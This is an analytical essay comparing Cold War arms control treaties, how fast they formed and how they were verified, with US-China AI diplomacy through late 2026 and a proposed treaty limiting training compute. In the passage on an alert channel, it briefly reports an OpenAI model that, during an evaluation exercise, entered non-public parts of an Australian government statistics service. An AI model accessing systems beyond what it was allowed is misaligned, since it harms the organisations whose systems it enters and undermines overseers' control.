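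In 1983, satellites revealed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. This serious violation was detected fairly quickly, but Soviet officials insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989.

### More warheads on the same missiles

SALT I did not limit warheads. By 1970 American engineers had learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target, using multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). A satellite photograph of a closed silo could not show how many warheads the missile inside carried.

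The United States deployed its first MIRVs in June 1970, seven months after the talks began. That spring, each government had proposed a ban that the other was almost certain to refuse. The American proposal would have stopped flight tests, which the Soviet Union had not yet begun, and required on-site inspections, which it did not want. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up by allowing tests, and it would have banned production, which satellites could not have monitored. A joint ban on flight tests would have been easier to monitor, though it would have preserved the American lead.

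The interim agreement expressly permitted "modernization and replacement" of missiles, in the text printed by the National Academies. American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, to about 10,000, and the Soviet number grew even faster from a lower base. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* concludes that the freeze, unlike the ABM Treaty, "was not significant as an arms control measure". That is a little harsh, since the freeze did stop the Soviet Union from building more silos, but it moved the competition to warheads, which the agreement did not count. Similarly, an AI treaty that counted only chips would not account for better algorithms.

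The United States also misjudged its lead in MIRVs. The Soviet Union began to deploy them in 1975, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads than American ones, and by the end of the decade American officials feared that these missiles could destroy American silos. Kissinger had already said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs. The next agreement, SALT II, limited missiles with multiple warheads and counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as carrying them. Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed it in June 1979. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

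### The missiles in Europe

The INF Treaty grew out of a Soviet advantage in intermediate-range missiles. From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe but not the United States. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe starting in 1983 and to offer talks in the meantime. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union destroyed the SS-20s and its older missiles of similar range. Talks opened in Geneva that month.

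This would have required the Soviet Union to give up missiles it had already deployed in exchange for the United States not deploying its own, and Moscow refused. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods, but both governments rejected it. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on 23 November 1983, the day after West Germany's parliament approved the deployment of the American missiles.

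The two governments agreed in January 1985 to resume talks, which opened on 12 March, one day after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev accepted the removal of all such missiles from Europe, but only if Reagan confined his planned missile defences to the laboratory. Reagan refused. Gorbachev dropped that condition on 28 February 1987 and accepted a worldwide ban in July.

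Gorbachev also accepted inspectors, which Soviet governments had resisted since 1946. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm on military exercises in Europe, the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to on-site inspections that it could not refuse. By the summer of 1987, American officials were more nervous about inspections than Soviet officials were. They had proposed inspections of almost any suspicious site, but when Moscow seemed ready to agree, American intelligence agencies and defence companies worried about Soviet visitors, and Washington withdrew the idea.

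Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors first checked each side's declared stocks, then watched the missiles' destruction, and could make a fixed number of short-notice visits each year. They were also stationed outside one missile factory in each country for up to 13 years. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, made a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20, so American inspectors measured what left the factory.

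A country can hide a mobile missile in a shed or a forest, so a numerical limit would have been hard to enforce with satellites alone. A complete ban was easier to check, because a single missile seen after the deadline would prove a violation. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

| Starting event | Date | Time to signature | Time to entry into force |
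|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's offer of talks | 12 December 1979 | 8 years | 8 years 6 months |
| Reagan's zero option | 18 November 1981 | 6 years 1 month | 6 years 6 months |
| Start of new talks | 12 March 1985 | 2 years 9 months | 3 years 3 months |
| Gorbachev drops the condition on missile defence | 28 February 1987 | 9 months | 15 months |

The zero option is the fairest starting point, because the final treaty was a broader version of it.

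### Why Moscow agreed

The American missiles clearly gave NATO something to trade. The Pershing II, the faster of the two types, could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes, and Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had removed a pistol from his country's head. But the missiles' arrival at first ended the talks, and Moscow went on rejecting the zero option for about three years, which weakens the common account that the missiles forced the Soviet Union to bargain. Albertson (2025), in *Life After New START*, calls the idea that the United States simply rearmed and then won good terms a "romanticized story". American officials and experts were deeply divided in the early 1980s, and the strategy worked only once they had a willing partner in Gorbachev.

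Economic strain gave Gorbachev a reason to want better relations. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* puts Soviet defence spending in the mid-1980s at 15 to 17% of GDP. However, the missiles were already built and were a small part of that burden, and the economy had also been in trouble under his predecessors. Economic strain therefore better explains why he wanted to end the wider competition than why he accepted this treaty in 1987.

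The other candidate is the war scare of 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces in Eastern Europe went on higher alert. An American intelligence review in 1990 concluded that the danger may have been serious, but historians such as Simon Miles doubt that Soviet leaders expected an attack. Reagan was surprised to learn that they might have expected one, and in January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech.

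The order of events weakens the case that the war scare led to the treaty. The Soviet delegation walked out less than two weeks after the exercise, and the treaty came four years later. The scare may have made Reagan more willing to talk, but he kept deploying the missiles and did not change his main demand.

Between 1983 and 1987 the American offer changed much less than the Soviet response, which suggests that Gorbachev was the main cause of the final agreement, although Moscow had decided to resume talks two months before he took office. The American missile deployment probably mattered too, because without it he would have had to give up the SS-20s without getting anything in return. An imagined treaty that depends on a new leader is therefore reasonable, but American negotiators could not control when Gorbachev took office.

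### How the treaties ended

The 1972 freeze was meant to last only until a fuller treaty replaced it. The ABM and INF treaties had no end date, but either party could leave with six months' notice if it decided its supreme interests were at stake. New START, signed in 2010, had a ten-year term that could be extended once by up to five years.

| Agreement | In force | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
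| SALT I interim agreement | 3 October 1972 | 3 October 1977 | 5 years |
| ABM Treaty | 3 October 1972 | 13 June 2002 | 29 years 8 months |
| INF Treaty | 1 June 1988 | 2 August 2019 | 31 years 2 months |
| New START | 5 February 2011 | 5 February 2026 | 15 years |

President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty because it banned nationwide defences, and he wanted to defend the whole country against a few missiles from a state such as North Korea. Russia objected but could not stop him. *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (Messmer, 2026) dates the decline of nuclear arms control between the two countries from this decision.

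The INF Treaty ended after a dispute about cheating. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001, as planned, so American officials relied on intelligence that they were reluctant to publish. They also wanted to be free to match China, which had never joined and had built many missiles of the banned ranges. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the treaty in August 2019.

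New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Unlike SALT I, it included on-site inspections and regular exchanges of data. The two governments extended the treaty in 2021, but inspectors had stopped visiting in 2020 because of COVID-19. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, President Vladimir Putin wanted Washington to end its support for Ukraine and to bring France and Britain into arms control talks before he would resume them.

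Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits, and the United States found no large breach. According to the American compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" at times. The treaty stayed in force until it expired, but by then there had been no inspections for almost six years.

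The treaty's negotiators expected a successor, and specialists disagree about why none came. Albertson blames Russia for refusing to negotiate seriously on American terms. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, blames Trump for letting the treaty expire without trying to replace it. Both seem partly right. Russia used arms control to put pressure on Washington over Ukraine, and Washington no longer wanted a treaty that left out China. According to Messmer, China's arsenal roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, and its growth made parity between the United States and Russia a weaker basis for a treaty.

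The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years, longer than the decade or two that Scott Alexander allows for the deal in *AI 2040*.

### After New START

No treaty has replaced New START. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe its numerical limits for another year, without inspections. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that negotiators in Abu Dhabi discussed an informal six-month arrangement around the time the treaty expired. When reporters asked whether there was such a deal, the White House spokesperson replied "Not to my knowledge", according to The New Arab's *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*.

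On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This was a unilateral promise that either government could undo, much like the testing moratorium of 1958. Trump wanted his experts to work on "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should already have begun because they would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

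Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no timetable, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they announced no arms control talks. China has long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's statement at the summit did not repeat this condition. That might be a small opening for negotiations, though Trump said that morning that China had asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons if China halted its build-up.

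The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). Negotiations had still not begun at the start of December. Even if both countries are still within the old limits, each now has to estimate the other's warheads mainly from satellites and other intelligence, and satellites still cannot see inside a missile.

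## Arms control agreements that formed quickly

Four cases involving Washington and Moscow suggest that arms control need not take decades. Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty 19 months after an American invitation. The Outer Space Treaty followed seven months after the superpowers presented rival drafts, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention less than two and a half years after President Nixon gave up American germ weapons. In autumn 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced large nuclear cuts eight days apart. By comparison, the missile treaties of 1972 and 1987 took five or six years to reach signature, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took nearly 13.

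### Antarctica, 1958 to 1959

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims and recognised none. Then Soviet scientists arrived for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme in 1957 and 1958. They built stations in the area Australia claimed and seemed likely to stay.

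At first Washington wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of Antarctica. In 1948 it had proposed a joint administration to the seven countries with territorial claims, but they could not agree on it. A draft policy that Boggs circulated in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat* (1957) recommended that the United States claim territory around January 1959 and help friendly governments to "exclude our most probable enemies". But the draft also described the continent as having little or no economic value and a strategic significance that "appears to be remote". Eisenhower had already doubted that any minerals there would be worth the cost of extraction, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council*.

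The State Department came to support international control of Antarctica before the military did. When its officials met the Joint Chiefs of Staff in January 1958, the Chiefs opposed the idea, and Admiral Arleigh Burke complained that the Soviet Union did not keep its agreements. The diplomat Paul Daniels replied that Soviet scientists would probably remain in Antarctica anyway, and that an international system would give Americans a better chance to see what they were doing (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting*). President Eisenhower sided with the diplomats, deciding in 1958 to set aside a territorial claim and invite the Soviet Union to the talks (Muntean 2025, *One century of US policy toward Antarctica*).

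The invitation to negotiate the Antarctic Treaty went out on 2 May 1958 to the countries that had done research in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year. Diplomats held 60 secret meetings over the next 18 months. A conference opened in Washington on 15 October 1959 and ended with the treaty's signing on 1 December. FAS's *Antarctic Treaty* notes that no insurmountable issue divided the conference, as might be expected after so much preparation. The treaty entered into force on 23 June 1961.

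The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. Any of the original parties may send observers to any station at any time, and NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* adds that they may inspect ships and aircraft unloading there. The negotiators did not settle the territorial claims but agreed that nothing a country did while the treaty was in force would strengthen or weaken a claim. The treaty has no end date and is still in force, although Time's *Disarming the Penguins* said it would last 34 years.

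The Soviet Union accepted these inspections while its negotiators in Geneva were resisting inspectors in the test ban talks. It probably did so because a visitor to an Antarctic weather station learned nothing that would help an enemy plan an attack, so the transparency-security trade-off hardly arose. The United States also had little to lose. The treaty preserved a continent that was already free of weapons, and Musto (2019), in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, reports that the administration liked that the terms would not affect wider disarmament talks "either favorably or unfavorably".

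Newspapers of the time treated Antarctica as a military danger. *The New York Times* warned that the Soviet Union could use launching pads there to blackmail the whole southern hemisphere. Beck, in *Fifty years on*, thinks that governments cared less about using the continent than about denying it to a rival. A ban suits both sides when each mainly wants to keep the other out. The timing was also lucky, since the Antarctic Treaty was signed five months before the U-2 affair.

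The United States had also been preparing for longer than 19 months. It held secret talks with Britain, Australia and New Zealand in October 1957, according to the Office of the Historian, and *The Return of Antarctica and the Origins and Future of Potential Conflict* (2014) traces six years of high-level American meetings, starting in 1953. But the 1948 proposal concerned who would govern the continent and left out the Soviet Union. That was largely a separate negotiation, so 19 months is a fair measure of the one that produced the treaty.

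### Outer space, 1966 to 1967

The Outer Space Treaty has a longer history. The U.S. Department of State's account starts in early 1957, before the first satellite, when the United States proposed international checks on the testing of space objects. The Soviet Union was testing its first intercontinental missile and did not accept. In September 1960, Eisenhower asked the UN General Assembly to apply the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to space. The Soviet Union would agree to keep space peaceful only if the United States closed the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles, and Western governments refused.

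The Soviet government dropped that condition after the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In September 1963 Gromyko said that his country wanted an agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and the American ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, said that the United States did not intend to put any there. On 17 October the General Assembly unanimously called on all states to keep them out of orbit. The two governments had accepted the main rule of the Outer Space Treaty more than three years before they signed it.

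On 16 June 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union both presented full drafts. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet one covered all of space. The United States accepted the wider scope, and by September negotiators in Geneva had settled most of the text, some of which they took almost word for word from the Antarctic Treaty. They spent the autumn negotiating access to bases on the Moon, reporting of space activities, and the use of military staff and equipment in exploration. Representatives of 60 countries signed the treaty in Washington on 27 January 1967, according to a note to Johnson's *Statement by the President Announcing the Reaching of an Agreement on an Outer Space Treaty* (1966). The US Senate approved it unanimously in April, and it entered into force on 10 October.

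The Outer Space Treaty bans its parties from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. They may use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes, without military bases or weapons tests. The treaty does not restrict military satellites, or missiles that pass through space on the way to a target, so it did not limit the main nuclear forces of the United States or the Soviet Union.

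Verification was not an obstacle because the treaty requires so little of it. American officials thought their own tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit well enough. The United States wanted unrestricted inspection on the Moon, as in Antarctica, but the Soviet Union argued that unannounced visits would be unsafe. The treaty allows reciprocal visits to stations there after reasonable notice. This was an easy concession in 1967 because no country had a station on the Moon.

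The superpowers were, however, racing to land people on the Moon. The treaty let that race continue but limited what the winner could gain, since no country may claim territory on the Moon or fortify it. This suited any government unsure of arriving first. Of these agreements, the treaty came closest to regulating a competition already under way, though the prize was mostly prestige.

### Germ weapons, 1969 to 1972

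In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Many governments were reluctant to give up chemical weapons unless they could be sure that others had done the same. The United States came to agree that biological weapons presented "less intractable problems", in the words of a history published by FAS, and that a ban on them should not have to wait for an agreement on chemical weapons.

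On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons unconditionally. American officials considered them unreliable in battle and thought they added little to a nuclear deterrent. The Soviet Union at first insisted on negotiating biological and chemical weapons together, but it dropped this demand in March 1971. By UNODA's account, the two governments presented identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention on 5 August, and the disarmament committee in Geneva finished its work on 28 September, less than eight weeks later. States signed the convention on 10 April 1972, and it entered into force on 26 March 1975, after President Gerald Ford completed US ratification.

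The Biological Weapons Convention bars its parties from developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes such as medicine. It also bans weapons designed to deliver them. This ban and the later Chemical Weapons Convention both depend on intent, but only the chemical convention has inspectors to check what a government says about its purposes. A party to the biological convention that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

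The Soviet government, one of the three that keep the convention's official copies, went on making biological weapons after signing it. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that Moscow set up soon after the signing and that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an encyclopedia article, describes the programme as active until at least that year, two decades after the signing.

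Speed was only part of the reason the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. Germ weapons are hard to inspect, because a plant that makes vaccines can also grow pathogens, and a militarily useful quantity is small. A Soviet government that refused to let inspectors look for nuclear tests would hardly have let them into its laboratories. If Western governments had insisted on inspection in 1971, they would probably have waited as long for a treaty as they did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Soviet programme would have continued in the meantime. Western governments also gave up very little by signing, since the United States had already decided to give up biological weapons.

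Without inspectors, Moscow could cheat, and the United States had no way to prove that it had stopped, so a suspicious Soviet official could assume that the Americans were cheating as well. The parties have since tried to fix this. In 1986 they agreed to exchange data on permitted research, and in 1991 they asked a group of experts to study possible means of verification, according to a summary from FAS. The convention still has no inspection system.

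### Eight days in 1991

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives dealt mainly with tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range arms intended for use on or near a battlefield. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched tactical weapons worldwide, and remove tactical weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, without waiting for a treaty. On 5 October Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts. In January 1992 Yeltsin confirmed them for Russia and went somewhat further.

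By contrast, the two governments had just spent nine years negotiating the START treaty, which they signed that July. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, credit the initiatives with deep reductions in tactical weapons and present them as an example of what presidents can do without asking their legislatures. The National Security Archive (2016) describes the combined effect as "real disarmament at lightning speed".

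Bush had an urgent reason to act. Hardliners in Moscow had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and the Soviet Union was breaking up with thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across its republics. Each government now wanted the other to keep firm control of its arsenal. The weapons had also lost most of their purpose. NATO had kept short-range missiles and nuclear artillery in West Germany to stop an invasion through Eastern Europe, but the Soviet alliance there had dissolved, and these weapons would have hit newly friendly countries.

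Eight days nevertheless understates how long the process took. As the National Security Archive points out, Bush was taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, so the US government had had a long time to consider the idea before the crisis gave it a reason to accept. The missile crisis of 1962 also followed a period of preparation, in which a partial test ban had already been proposed.

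Bush and Gorbachev saved time by doing without a common text, ratification or inspections, all of which slow treaties down. In *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, Corin calls their commitments politically rather than legally binding, and not verifiable. Either president could have reversed course without breaking a treaty, and neither side could confirm how many warheads the other had destroyed or still had. Bush did not think he had time to negotiate a treaty that counted tactical warheads, because it would have needed inspectors inside storage bunkers, and agreeing to that might have taken years.

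Daniel Kokotajlo's suggestion that America regulate its own AI companies first and then invite China to follow partly resembles the approach of Nixon and Bush, who both moved first and let Moscow respond. They could do this because they were giving up weapons that their own officials no longer considered important. Gorbachev's government was also in no position to exploit the gap Bush left, but Soviet leaders had more freedom to exploit the one Nixon left in 1969, and they did.

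### How quick they were

Each agreement looks slower if the count starts earlier, but the Antarctic Treaty is the only one that took more than a decade to reach signature on any of the counts below.

| Agreement | Starting event | Date | Time to signature | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | American plans for joint administration | 1948 | about 11 years | about 13 years |
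| Antarctic Treaty | American invitation | 2 May 1958 | 1 year 7 months | 3 years 2 months |
| Outer Space Treaty | Eisenhower's UN speech | 22 September 1960 | 6 years 4 months | 7 years 1 month |
| Outer Space Treaty | UN resolution | 17 October 1963 | 3 years 3 months | 4 years |
| Outer Space Treaty | Rival drafts | 16 June 1966 | 7 months | 1 year 4 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | British proposal | 1968 | about 4 years | about 7 years |
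| Biological Weapons Convention | Nixon's renunciation | 25 November 1969 | 2 years 5 months | 5 years 4 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Identical drafts | 5 August 1971 | 8 months | 3 years 8 months |

The table omits the 1991 initiatives because nobody signed them. Eisenhower's speech is the better starting point for the space treaty because he was already proposing the approach that governments eventually adopted. The seven months after the rival drafts cover only the final round of negotiations, as do the ten days of talks in Moscow in 1963. The British plan is the better starting point for the biological convention because Nixon's renunciation was a decision about American forces, not a proposal to other countries. By this stricter count, the three treaties took between 19 months and a little over six years to reach signature, which refutes the claim that arms control agreements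 must take decades.

### What the rivals were still racing to build

None of the four agreements limited a capability that both rivals were still racing to acquire and thought decisive. For most of the period, that capability was the long-range nuclear missile. Both countries were building their first intercontinental missiles when they signed the Antarctic Treaty. The space treaty came in the middle of the Soviet missile buildup and did not slow it. When governments signed the biological convention, American engineers were fitting missiles with multiple warheads and Soviet engineers were trying to catch up. The fourth agreement came in the autumn of 1991, when the race was nearly over.

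The biological convention is the hardest of the four to classify, because the Soviet Union plainly valued germ weapons. But it was the only one of the rivals still building them, and the convention failed to stop it. If anything, this case suggests that a quick agreement without inspection is least reliable when one party still wants the weapon.

The State Department calls the Antarctic and space treaties "nonarmament" agreements, since they kept weapons out of places that had none. Such a ban can be agreed quickly because nobody has to dismantle anything, no general's career or company's business depends on the weapon yet, and neither side knows which of them it would favour. Governments get these advantages only if they act early. But in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, American and Chinese developers are already competing at the frontier when their governments agree, and one side believes it is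 ahead.

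## AI diplomacy and draft AI treaties, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in May 2024. By the start of December 2026, their governments had agreed to hold regular talks, to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents and, according to the US government, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They had announced no limit on how capable either country's AI may become. A few researchers have drafted such limits in case governments later want them.

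### Geneva and Lima

At a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official exchange on AI, according to Fudan University. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but largely didn't address each other's concerns. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions, which by then included controls on selling China the best AI chips. Washington wanted to discuss AI's dangers separately from the competition over it, but Beijing saw the restrictions as part of the same subject.

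No second round followed under Biden, and the change of president in January 2025 probably lengthened the gap. When news of new talks leaked in July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. The talks took place 28 months after the Geneva round.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The promise required very little change from the United States, which had adopted a similar rule as its own policy in 2022. It would also be very hard to verify. The software that advises commanders and transmits their orders is among a nuclear power's most closely guarded secrets, and an inspector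 who understood it well enough to confirm the promise might also learn how to disrupt it.

### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo said the two countries needed to work together to develop AI and to govern it better. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' reactions, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

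The first session took four months to arrange. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York for talks mainly about trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports in a single sentence that they also discussed AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system there for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Putting trade negotiators in charge gave AI a place in talks that both governments were keen to continue, but it also means a dispute over tariffs could interrupt discussions about AI, as wars and spy planes interrupted the Cold War negotiations.

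Xi then made a state visit to Washington and met Trump at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and should together prevent its misuse. It also reported Trump as saying that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it. But the headline of the Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs.

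The White House published the results late on 25 September, five days after the New York talks, and Beijing followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. In both, the governments establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

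They also use different names for the subject. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and called the new forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese text calls it the AI Dialogue. The difference is harmless in an announcement, but a treaty would have to define its terms. A limit on "superintelligence" in the usual sense would affect only systems better than the best human experts, but under the White House's definition it could apply to an ordinary chatbot.

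Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

### An alert channel without a definition

On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. A case from June 2026 shows why these questions are difficult. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual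 patients' records. An American official might reasonably regard this as a matter for OpenAI and Australia, but if a Chinese model had done the same to an American agency, American officials would want to know immediately whether anyone had ordered it.

The channel is meant to help with cases like the second one. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Even with shared criteria, each government would decide for itself whether to send a warning. It might stay silent, because a warning would reveal either a weakness in its safeguards or a capability it has not announced.

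LaRoche compares the channel to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "some" have likened it to a "red telephone". The comparison seems to come from journalists and analysts, since Berkowitz names no official who made it and neither government mentioned the Cold War when announcing the channel. The 1963 hotline was also more settled, because Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum that took effect the same day.

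### The Shenzhen understanding

In a speech on 10 November about Washington's aims for the dialogue, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed testing or human control as topics for the dialogue.

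Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on the military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways. One was that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is much weaker, because it would let a drone choose its own targets once a person had launched the operation.

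The Chinese account leaves unclear which version Xi accepted. In Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article does not mention military decisions. It uses the phrase "super intelligence" once, in its summary of Trump's remarks, and uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI in Xi's remarks. The two leaders may well have agreed on something more specific at the meeting, but the public evidence for it comes only from the American side.

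A rule requiring human involvement would also miss some of the danger. In the one-day war scare in Jackson Wagner's contest entry, AI systems recommend deployments that alarm the other side. A general could approve such recommendations within seconds, which would satisfy the rule but provide little protection.

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but neither the Chinese account of the summit nor AsiaOne's report of his interview mentions a session. No public report of a separate meeting had appeared by the start of December.

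| Date | Outcome | Public record | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts | None |
| May 2026 | Plan for a dialogue on AI | Chinese foreign ministry statement | None needed |
| 25 and 26 September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Nearly identical statements by both governments | No published rules on what to report |
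| 19 November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | American account; the Chinese account mentions only human control of AI | None |

None of these agreements appears to be legally binding. The Lima and Shenzhen understandings come closest to arms control, since they concern how armed forces use weapons, but both leave each government to judge its own compliance.

The competition over chips continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. In *AI 2027*, American officials reject a treaty for similar reasons.

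### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute, an American nonprofit, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would stop developing more dangerous AI until they could do so safely, but people could keep using existing AI.

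The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total and requires monitoring of runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times the upper limit to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The leading companies would therefore have to stop training new frontier models.

To enforce the limit, the coalition would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second on the kind of arithmetic used in training, so 16 of them running constantly would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. In practice the run would take longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Inspectors would therefore have years to find a group training a single forbidden model on a cluster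 just below the 16-chip threshold.

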